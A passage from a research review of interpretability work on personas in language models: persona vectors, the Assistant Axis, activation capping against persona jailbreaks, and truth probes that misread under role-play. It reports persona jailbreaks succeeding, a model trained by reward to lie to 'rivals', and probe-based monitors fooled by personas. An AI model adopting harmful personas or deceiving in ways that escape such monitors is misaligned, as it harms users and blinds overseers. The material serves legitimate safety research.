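The early vectors worked for steering even though they pointed in rather different directions from the final ones. The cosine between the earliest usable vector and its counterpart at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine very close to 0, so the vectors do resemble each other, but only about 9% of the early vector's squared length ($0.3^2$) lies along the final direction. Steering successfully with a vector therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct direction for a trait, since two vectors that both make a model more evil can point in largely different directions.

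### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of averaging to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the tested model had taken on the role. For each role with enough usable answers, they averaged the hidden states at a middle layer to get a role vector.

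Lu and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among several hundred vectors. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 across the whole range of roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

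The Assistant Axis is the average state of the default assistant minus the average of all the role vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

Steering along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their usual identity. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models much less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time.

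One weakness is that a role vector averages over words the model wrote in character. A bard's verse and a consultant's report would produce different hidden states even if the model had no representation of the speaker, so part of the main component may be writing style. The same problem affects one argument that the axis comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's answers to the base version of Gemma and got nearly identical components, but two models given the same text might well represent its style similarly. Their steering of base models is better evidence. When steered toward the assistant end of the axis, Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B completed "My job is to" with more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings.

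### Drift during conversations

A model can also move along the axis without being assigned a persona. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

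The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model at the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one conversation, a jailbreak had made Qwen take on the persona of a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its state returned to the assistant range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in about half of the repeated runs.

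To test whether the movement mattered, Lu and colleagues stopped the state from going below a set value on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the rule adds $2v$ to raise it to 5, but if the projection is already 6, the rule changes nothing. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. So position on the axis partly causes the behavior.

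Position on the axis captures only part of a persona. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon is much more willing to give harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, position on the axis correlated moderately (.39 to .52) with harmful answers in the next turn.

### Shared features and added ones

A sparse autoencoder can split these broad directions into narrower ones. It is a separate network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Chen and colleagues used one to split their evil vector and found features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

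Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare the default assistant with assigned personas and with characters in stories. They gave Gemma 3 4B emotional messages from users and had it reply as itself or as one of four personas: a CD-store janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot, and a dog called Poppy. In a third condition, the model wrote stories. From tens of thousands of features, they kept those that distinguished the conditions and had a clear effect when used for steering, which left between 108 and 225 at each of three layers.

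The personas added to the assistant more than they replaced it. Features that produce typical assistant behavior, such as offering reassurance, stayed active in all four personas. Even at the latest layer, a feature for being a language model developed by Google was active in 11% to 68% of the personas' samples. The first addition was a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing the two features that make up its clearest part made the model sound like an assistant attempting a character, and amplifying them produced vivid writing from inside the role. The table gives the percentage of samples in which three features were active.

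| Feature | Default assistant | Four personas | Requested stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, feature 4360 | 7.7% | 91% to 100% | 100% |
| Immersion, feature 133 | 4.3% | 45% to 100% | 100% |
| Validating the user's feelings | at least 99.5% | at least 99.5% | at most 2.2% |

The 45% figure is for Jane, whose manner is closest to the assistant's. Immersion could also start when the model had not been given a role. Feature 133 was active in 23% of the default assistant's samples when the user expressed stress and in 16% when the user was angry, and some of these replies included stage directions. This is probably related to the drift that Lu and colleagues measured in emotional conversations.

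Each persona also added features of its own, mostly in later layers. At layer 9 of 34, the robot had little besides a technology feature, and Poppy had little besides a dog feature. By layer 17, Jamy had features for hard work and a gritty tone, and Jane had features for teaching and friendliness. The number of features that all four personas shared with the assistant fell from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. This agrees with an earlier finding by Cintas and colleagues (2025), cited by Danilov and colleagues, that representations of different personas diverge most in the later layers.

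The best evidence here for a stable space comes from Danilov and colleagues, who steered the default assistant with features for tone and content, many of them most active in the personas. At layer 9, all of these features had a consistent effect. At layer 22, 94% of the tone features and 71% of the content features still did. A direction that makes the dog persona sound childlike therefore mostly makes the assistant sound childlike too, although the lower figure for content suggests that some meanings may change in later layers.

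The "shared core" should be interpreted cautiously. Every user message in the persona and assistant conditions had some emotional content, so a feature for validating feelings might be active simply because someone upset is waiting for a reply. The stories had no such person, which could explain why the feature was missing there. More importantly, a sparse autoencoder uses the same fixed list of directions in every context, so it can only describe a persona as a change in which features are active and how strongly. If a persona rotated the truth direction slightly, the autoencoder would spread that change over other features instead of representing it as a rotation.

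### Where the persona enters

Activation patching can trace the same process from its start. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told Llama 3.2 1B that it was a particular kind of student and gave it multiple-choice exam questions. The prompts differed in a single word, such as "good" or "bad". Negative descriptions lowered the probability the model gave to the correct option only slightly, by an average of 0.0027 compared with positive ones.

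They then chose questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as another. During the wrong run, they replaced the output of one component with its output from the right run and measured how far the correct answer recovered. The components that mattered most were the first few feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and a set of attention layers in the middle of the model, which carry information between tokens. In the first feed-forward layer, replacing the output at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as replacing it at every token.

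Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a description of the persona at the persona word and that the middle layers carry it to where the answer forms. The two prompts differ only at that word, so any effect has to begin there, which makes the first finding less surprising. The second finding is a problem for the view that a persona is a strictly uniform shift. Attention carries different amounts of information from the persona word to different later tokens, so there is no reason to expect every token to receive the same vector.

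The immersion features in Gemma were also uneven across tokens. Feature 4360 was active on only 1% to 3% of them and feature 133 on 21% to 43%, mainly while a character was speaking. Averaging their activity over a whole answer would make both look like a steady push in one direction.

### What an average difference leaves out

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are both differences between averages, and one can work out exactly what such a difference misses. Write the state for item $x$ under persona $c$ as

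$$h_c(x) = h_0(x) + v_c + r_c(x)$$

where $v_c$ is the average change over all items and $r_c(x)$ is whatever is left over for that item. By definition, the leftovers average to zero. Subtracting one average from another therefore returns $v_c$, whether the leftovers are negligible or enormous.

The earlier two-dimensional example with four endpoints shows how misleading this can be. The last column below gives the share of the change that the average vector explains, which is $\|v_c\|^2$ divided by the average squared distance the points moved.

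| Change | Average difference | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Add (3,1) to every point | (3, 1) | 100% |
| Move B's positive end to (2,2) | (0.5, 0) | 25% |
| Turn the whole plane a quarter clockwise | (0, −1) | 25% |

All three changes produce a "persona vector", even the one in the second row, where three of the four points didn't move. The share explained is high only for the true shift, so it is a better test for a shift than whether a vector exists. But a low share can't distinguish a rotation from a rearrangement.

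In Lu and colleagues' study, the components of persona space account for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in hidden states when the models answer ordinary chat messages as the default assistant. These percentages measure how much everyday variation lies along persona directions, not how much of the change from assistant to ghost is the same for every question.

Steering experiments can't settle whether a persona is only a shift along a direction either. If adding a vector makes a model behave like a character, the vector is enough to cause that behavior, but a persona prompt may have other effects too. For example, rating answers for evil would not reveal whether the prompt had also moved the model's representation of claims about the aether closer to that of true claims. The protection gap in the historical-persona study is one sign that persona prompts do have effects beyond a shift along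 a direction.

Removing a direction is more informative, and activation capping comes close to removing one. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen with capped activations no longer moved away from the assistant end of the axis. It still accepted the role of the broker, but it steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused. The role therefore depended on something other than the position on the axis. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction is probably too simple a description of the Assistant.

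Whether a persona is a pure shift can also depend on the layer. Adding the same vector to every state at layer 16 is a pure shift at that layer, but the later layers are not linear and can shift different states differently. A persona could therefore begin as a uniform shift and rearrange the concepts a few layers later. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the angles between concepts changed under political personas.

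## The view that a persona rearranges the relations between concepts

As in the two-dimensional example, shifting or rotating the whole space doesn't change the angles between semantic axes, and neither does stretching it evenly. So if the cosine between two axes changes when researchers rebuild both under a persona, some concepts must have moved relative to others. Kozlowski and colleagues found many such changes after adding a single sentence to the system prompt.

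### Two political personas

The sentence was either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, Kozlowski and colleagues also ran the model with no system prompt and with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant. They started from the 10,000 most common English words and removed function words and the words that define the axes, which left 9,493. They computed each word's representation and all 33 axes separately under each of the four conditions. The main results come from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

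Earlier work gives some reason to trust these axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes in much the same way and compared them with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. On every scale, the words' positions on the axis correlated with their average human ratings, with correlations ranging from above .3 to above .8. The angles between axes also predicted which scales had correlated human ratings. The study used no personas, so it only supports the axes as measures of how Americans in general use words.

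With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak correlation between "liberal" and "good" (r = .21), which rose to .75 under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona the direction reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (r = .79).

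These correlations could arise without thousands of words moving. Each axis depends on only 20 words, and movement among those could tilt the liberal–conservative axis toward the good–bad axis. Positions on the two axes would then become correlated even if every other word stayed where it was. The cosines between axes show the change more directly. In the table, a positive number means that the pole lies on the liberal side, and a negative number means that it lies on the conservative side.

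| Pole | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (not them) | .52 | −.48 |
| Good | .39 | −.47 |
| Successful | .40 | −.45 |
| Strong | .37 | −.46 |
| Wise | .39 | −.37 |

Without a system prompt, all five cosines were between −.03 and .10. This is slightly puzzling, because under the same condition the model tends to endorse liberal positions and dispute conservative ones. The geometry of isolated words evidently does not fully predict a model's political responses.

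Three other axes also changed considerably. "Collective" was aligned with "strong", "successful", "us" and "good" under the liberal persona (.29 to .38) but almost unrelated to them under the conservative persona (.02 to .07). "Hard", as opposed to "soft", was closer to "conservative" (.39 against .08), "strong" (.55 against .26) and "certain" (.46 against .20) under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. "Feminine" was weakly aligned with "us" under the liberal persona (.19), and "masculine" was weakly aligned with "strong" under the conservative one (.18). Kozlowski and colleagues point out that political psychologists have found similar differences between American liberals and conservatives, the largest of which is how each group feels about the two parties.

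### Agreement with other models and with partisan writing

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families. In each model, they took all 528 pairs of the 33 axes and subtracted each pair's cosine under the conservative persona from its cosine under the liberal persona. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the average correlation between two models' differences was .84. Switching persona therefore changes largely the same relations in the same direction across these models.

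A second comparison used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it. Kozlowski and colleagues trained one set of vectors on liberal writing and another on conservative writing, using about 69 million tokens for each. The texts were news articles, podcast transcripts and campaign emails, with liberal outlets such as NPR and HuffPost and conservative ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The differences between the two sets of vectors correlated with the differences between the personas at an average of .64 across the eight models. They provisionally conclude that the prompt "spins up" a space like the one that training only on that side's texts would produce.

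That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the correlation. An r of .64 means the two sets of differences share about 41% of their variance. The 528 pairs are also far from independent, because 32 of them involve the liberal–conservative axis, which changed much more than any other. A model that had learned only that each side approves of itself would do well on those 32. Repeating the comparison without them would show whether the less obvious changes also match partisan writing. The word2vec settings add a little more doubt, because Kozlowski and colleagues chose them after trying several, without preregistering them.

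### How much of the space changes

Kozlowski and colleagues analyze differences because the two personas' spaces are very similar overall. "Lawyer" stays close to "attorney" under both, and the kind–cruel axis stays close to good–bad. Subtraction removes everything the personas have in common, so the correlation of .84 measures agreement about the pattern of change, not its size. Most relations barely change between the personas, though a few reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes differed by .86, but the average difference over all 528 pairs was .099.

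The size of the difference also depends on which tokens are measured. The figures so far come from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer a question about the word. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, they found almost the same pattern (r = .95), but the average difference fell from .099 to .048.

This matters because the last token may already contain the beginnings of an answer. By the last token of the prompt 'When you hear "Republican", what comes to mind?', a model playing a liberal has probably started to form a critical reply. Its internal state there would lean toward "bad" even if its underlying concept of a Republican hadn't changed. Someone who thinks that personas change only the answers could reasonably explain part of the result this way. The differences are also weak in the early layers and become clear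 only about halfway through the model, which fits this explanation. Averaging over tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the average still includes the last token. Measuring at the word "Republican" itself would be a better test.

The liberal and conservative personas are also a special case, because the two groups are opponents in a single national dispute and much of what each writes is about the other. The same isn't true of, say, Turkish and Dutch people, so the result may not extend to prompts that name a country.

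Other kinds of context, however, do move concepts unevenly. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured the hidden state at the word naming the concept in 23 base models. They compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general facts. Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount, and the main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in these movements.

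The unevenness was partly systematic. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (correlations of −.21 to −.41), and words with many close neighbors in meaning moved a shorter distance (−.22 to −.32). Hu and colleagues also used the pattern of movements in one model to predict, better than chance, how unseen words would move in another.

Their figures are also consistent with a shared shift. The average squared angle between a word's movement and the average direction was .43 to .75 in squared radians, or a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. If the movements had nothing in common, the angle would be about 90 degrees. A movement at 38 degrees to the shared direction has about 62% of its squared length along it, and one at 50 degrees has about 41%. For these prompts, the shared shift and the word-by-word remainder are therefore roughly comparable in size.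 Studies of personas need to report the same kind of figure, because the proportions may differ for a persona.

Stating the relations between concepts outright in a prompt can have a stronger effect than assigning a political persona, which leaves the model to infer them. According to *Context Is King* (2026), a rule in the prompt can determine whether a set of concepts forms a cycle or a branching tree in the hidden states, even when this contradicts the arrangement learned in pretraining.

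### A simpler account with one shared direction

A change in the angles between concepts doesn't mean that every concept has taken on a new meaning. Suppose that the good–bad direction $g$ is the same under every persona, and that the persona adds some of it to each item according to how much the character likes that item:

$$h_c(x) = h_0(x) + v_c + \beta_c(x)\,g$$

Here $\beta_c(x)$ is large for things that persona $c$ likes and negative for things it dislikes. If the liberal persona likes liberal words more than conservative ones by an average of $t$, the liberal–conservative axis changes from $a$ to $a + t\,g$. For an axis of length 1 that starts at right angles to $g$, the new cosine with $g$ is

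$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

This equals .39, the value under the liberal persona, when $t = .42$, and −.47, the value under the conservative persona, when $t = -.53$. So adding about half the axis's length along one fixed direction would be enough to reproduce the reversal.

The other rows of the table would largely follow from this, because "us", "successful", "strong" and "wise" are positive words that probably lie close to "good" already. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that three components account for more than 45% of the variation among their axes in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. If the 32 axes were all at right angles to one another, three components would account for about 9%. The first component closely matches positive versus negative evaluation. So the five changes in the table may mostly reflect a single change.

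This account falls between the second and third answers. "Liberal" does move relative to "good", but "good" itself remains a stable direction. The account fits the changes in "hard" less easily, because "certain" is less obviously a term of praise. However, "hard" also moved toward "good" under the conservative persona, with a cosine of .29 compared with −.02 under the liberal one. Removing the good–bad direction from every axis before comparing them would show how much rearrangement remains.

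Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that personas share an evaluative direction in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose. They used these choices to calculate how strongly the default assistant preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict this score from hidden states. They then read the probe while the model carried out harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. The harmless versions scored 4.52 higher on average under the assistant, while the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher under an evil persona.

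The difference in wording doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a separate text-encoding model, and it still scored the harmless versions 1.01 higher when given the evil persona's conversations. Steering along the original direction also moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across six other personas.

The probe was less accurate at predicting other personas' preferences. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −.15 with the assistant's and at .24 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore predicted them better than the assistant's preferences did, but only weakly. Probes were also biased toward the persona that supplied their training data. Personas therefore seem to share only part of their evaluative representation.

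Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the political-persona study, even has a single partisan direction. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train probes that identify the author's party. At layer 18, one direction ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. Adding or subtracting this direction, without any persona prompt, changed how the model completed "Medicare for All would". One completion praised comprehensive coverage, and the other predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers".

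One direction did not capture everything about partisanship. The simple difference between the average Republican and Democratic states separated the tweets much less well (about 72%). Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. Some completions still had a clear political slant after the layer-18 direction was removed. When steered to the right, the model still generated text saying that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions.

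Later layers could be turning the shift in Tam's result into the rearrangement seen in the angles. The partisan probe was already reliable by layer 14, shortly before the differences between the political personas became clear. To test this, one could add Tam's vector at layer 18 without a persona prompt and rebuild the 33 axes at layer 24. If their angles changed in the same way as under the personas, a shift along a direction would be causing the rearrangement.

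### Steering one concept and rating another

The new angles could be a by-product that the model never uses, whether or not one direction explains them. To check this, Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one axis and measured the effect on another. For example, they asked the model whether it associates a term more with "good" or with "bad" while pushing its state toward "soft" or "hard". The resulting change in the log odds of "good" over "bad" is the spillover from soft–hard to good–bad. They measured spillover for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes, averaging over 1,000 words for each pair.

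If the model uses the relations between concepts, the spillover should be large when two axes are closely aligned and small when they are unrelated. It should also depend on how the axes align under the active persona. For example, if "feminine" lies closer to "good" under the liberal persona, steering toward "feminine" should raise the ratings of "good" more under that persona. The table shows the correlations between three sets of cosines and the spillovers under each persona.

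| Cosines used for the prediction | Spillovers under liberal persona | Spillovers under conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona's | .59 | .74 |
| The helpful assistant's | .54 | .64 |
| The opposite persona's | .44 | .57 |

Each persona's own geometry gave the best predictions, but the opposite persona's geometry still did fairly well, as expected given how similar the two spaces are overall. A more demanding test compares the differences between the personas. When two axes were more closely aligned in the liberal persona than in the conservative one, the spillover between them also tended to be larger in the liberal persona. Across all pairs of axes, the differences in alignment and spillover correlated at .69.

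Kozlowski and colleagues' result is somewhat weakened because they added the steering vector at the last token, which directly produces the answer. Under the liberal persona, the liberal–conservative axis already contains some of the good–bad direction, so adding it there could push the answer toward "good" even if the later layers made no use of any relation between the two concepts.

Kozlowski and Boutyline avoided the problem in the original version of this experiment by adding the vector only at the tokens of the word that the model was rating, so the answer could change only through how the model processed that word. The spillovers still followed the angles between the axes, although they were much weaker in the larger model. Repeating this stricter version under political personas would better test whether the model uses the rearranged relations.

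### Fixed probes on contested claims

A change in geometry also affects anyone who reads a model's states with a fixed probe. Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth and morality probes with no system prompt, then applied them unchanged under the political personas. They trained the truth probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, and the morality probes on 8,000 matched actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick. An ordinary kind of probe used the whole hidden state, a second kind used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and a third was made from the representations of words like "true" and "false".

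On ordinary statements without a persona, the truth probes were right 94% to 99% of the time and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy on these statements stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

On contested statements, the probe readings depended heavily on the persona. Kozlowski and colleagues used 360 claims on subjects such as election integrity and climate change, and 300 actions on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. Half of each set expressed views that liberals would probably endorse, and the other half conservative views. For the liberal claims, the ordinary truth probe gave a median probability of 86% with no system prompt and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, all three truth probes gave medians well below 50%. The reversal was even clearer for the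 conservative moral stances, where the median probabilities for "acceptable" were 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

Many conservative factual claims still had low truth scores under the conservative persona. This matched the model's answers, which rarely denied climate change even when it was told to be a conservative Republican. The overall pattern also varied between models, and in Gemma 3 4B the truth scores of the conservative claims moved in the unexpected direction.

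These results are best understood as a finding about measurement. A monitor that relies on such a probe could flag a claim of massive voter fraud as false under one persona and pass it as true under another, even with the probe unchanged. This doesn't show that the model believes the claim under the second persona, because the probes read the state just before the reply and may partly predict what the character is about to say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* raises a similar doubt about whether its truth probe tracks truth or plausibility.

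The probe's steady accuracy on ordinary statements also suggests that the truth direction keeps most of its meaning. If a persona had thoroughly rearranged the space around that direction, the probe should have misclassified statements about films and rivers as well. Contested claims seem instead to move along a direction that otherwise stays in place.

### Factuality over a conversation

A probe that seems to measure truth may instead measure which answer the model is supposed to give. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both answers in turn and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to separate factual from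 non-factual answers.

To summarize its readings, they calculated a margin. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\left[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\right]$$

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so a uniform shift can't explain a change of sign.

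The control was a short conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the reverse of every real answer. It included two examples, in one of which the model said that the Earth is bigger than the Sun. After this, the margin on ordinary factual questions became negative, and the same happened with a probe for ethics. Two silly examples are unlikely to have changed what the model represents about physics. The probe had probably learned to recognize the expected answer, which is normally also the true one.

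Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, with labels based on the real facts in both cases. The probe had to find a direction that indicated the truth even when the model was supposed to say the opposite.

They then tested it on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had. For general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. These results held at most layers from the point where factuality first becomes readable, about a third of the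 way through the model.

The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage that were correct in each setting.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
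| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The change was also easy to reverse. When the conversation was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange where the user announces an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions rose most of the way to zero but stayed negative. The added exchange also lowered the margin on general facts, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

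Stories had much less effect than conversations. A story about a civilization inside the Sun hardly changed the readings, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name changed them only somewhat more. The reversal therefore seems to depend on whether the model is speaking as someone who holds the view, not merely on whether strange claims appear earlier in the text. The results were similar when Gemma took part in a live version of the consciousness conversation, so it made little difference whether Gemma had written the earlier replies itself.

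Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play and doubt that the model's knowledge has changed. The results are therefore consistent with the role-play account of chatbots, but they contradict the simple version in which a role leaves the truth representation unchanged. They also differ from the political-persona study's results, because Lampinen and colleagues measured where answers fall along one direction (the margin) and not the angles between concepts. An answer about chakras can move from the non-factual side to the factual side without the direction itself changing, and the stable readings for general facts suggest that this is roughly what happens.

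The opposite-day control protects the probe against only one trick, a blanket instruction to invert every answer. A probe could pass this test and still track what the current speaker would say in all other situations. In the consciousness and chakras conversations, the readings and the model's answers changed together, so the experiment can't separate the two. The "factual" answer to whether a model has experiences is also disputed and depends partly on what its developers trained it to say. The chakra questions have clearer factual answers, but they come from a single conversation.

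The change can matter in practice, because a conversation can reverse the effect of steering. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that normally made the model more likely to say yes. Steering along it after the chakras conversation made the model more likely to say no to questions about chakras, while after the consciousness conversation it had its usual effect. This direction came from a different token than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't establish that the factuality readings themselves cause anything.

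Model size seems to matter too. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day effect in Qwen3 14B, but the model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so they could not test the effect of conversations on those questions.

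Several other findings suggest that truth directions depend on their context. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that merely asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the geometry of truth probes trained on that model. But a model can still represent the truth when a probe reads it in reverse. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained in one role ranked cases in reverse order when applied to another, while a probe trained on both roles recovered the correct ranking.

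## Whether the model changes or the probe misreads it

Much of the evidence so far has the same form: a probe gives a different reading under a persona, and researchers infer something about the model's representations. But a reading can change for reasons that have little to do with the property the probe is supposed to measure. A probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$. If a persona changes the state for item $x$ by an average vector $v_c$ plus a remainder $r_c(x)$ particular to that item, as in the earlier decomposition, the score changes by

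$$w \cdot v_c + w \cdot r_c(x)$$

The first term is the same for every item, and the second varies. A single changed score doesn't show which term is responsible, or whether $w$ picked out the right property to begin with.

### Four explanations of a changed reading

Suppose a truth probe scores a sentence about the aether as false under the default assistant and as true under a Darwin persona. Any of the following could explain the change:

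- The property has changed. The model now represents the aether as real, and the probe's direction still stands for truth.
- The direction has rotated. The model separates true from false statements as well as before, but along a line that no longer matches the probe's weights.
- All states have shifted. Every score has risen by the same amount, so the aether looks truer, but so does everything else.
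- The probe was reading something else. In its training data, truth went together with another property, such as the answer the model was about to give, and only that other property has changed.

Two further tests help to tell these apart. One applies the frozen probe to ordinary facts, such as which country Paris is in. The other refits the probe on ordinary facts under the persona and then scores the aether sentence again. If only one explanation held at a time, the results would look like this:

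| Explanation | Frozen probe on ordinary facts | Refitted probe on the aether |
|---|---|---|
| The property has changed | Scores stay the same | Still true |
| The direction has rotated | Ranking gets worse | False again |
| All states have shifted | Scores rise, but the ranking stays the same | False again |
| The probe was reading something else | Scores stay the same if Darwin's answers are the true ones | Probably still true |

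The two hardest explanations to tell apart are that the property changed and that the probe reads something else, because they can give the same results on both tests. For example, Darwin knew where Paris was, so when a model playing Darwin is asked about it, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe refitted on such questions could learn to detect either the true answer or the model's upcoming answer.

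### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Dylan Jayabahu isolates this problem with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the number. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. A truth probe's training label is always the true number.

| Who asks | True answer | Instructed answer | Probe's training label | Instructed answer and label |
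|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | agree |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | differ |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | differ |

If researchers train the probe only on allies' questions, a probe that follows the instructed answer and one that follows the truth both fit the labels perfectly, so the training data favors neither. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Training only on rivals' questions doesn't solve the problem, because the instructed answer is then always the opposite of the label. A probe can still fit perfectly by giving the instructed answer a negative weight. If the training data includes both allies' and rivals' questions, the instructed answer would need a positive weight for allies and a negative one for rivals, but a linear probe has only one set of weights. Adding a weight for who is asking doesn't help, because it shifts the probe's scores for both rival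 rows by the same amount. To fit all four rows, a linear probe has to use something in the hidden state besides the instructed answer and the asker.

The usual score for such probes is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. On rivals' questions, the truth and the instructed answer are exact opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two always add up to 1.

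Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies alone had an AUROC of .006 for the true answer on rivals' questions and .994 for the instructed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of question ranked the true numbers perfectly on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

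The probe trained on both kinds of question had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the number outright, so the probe may simply detect a copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached a perfect score in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, no model learned to deceive reliably in this harder version.

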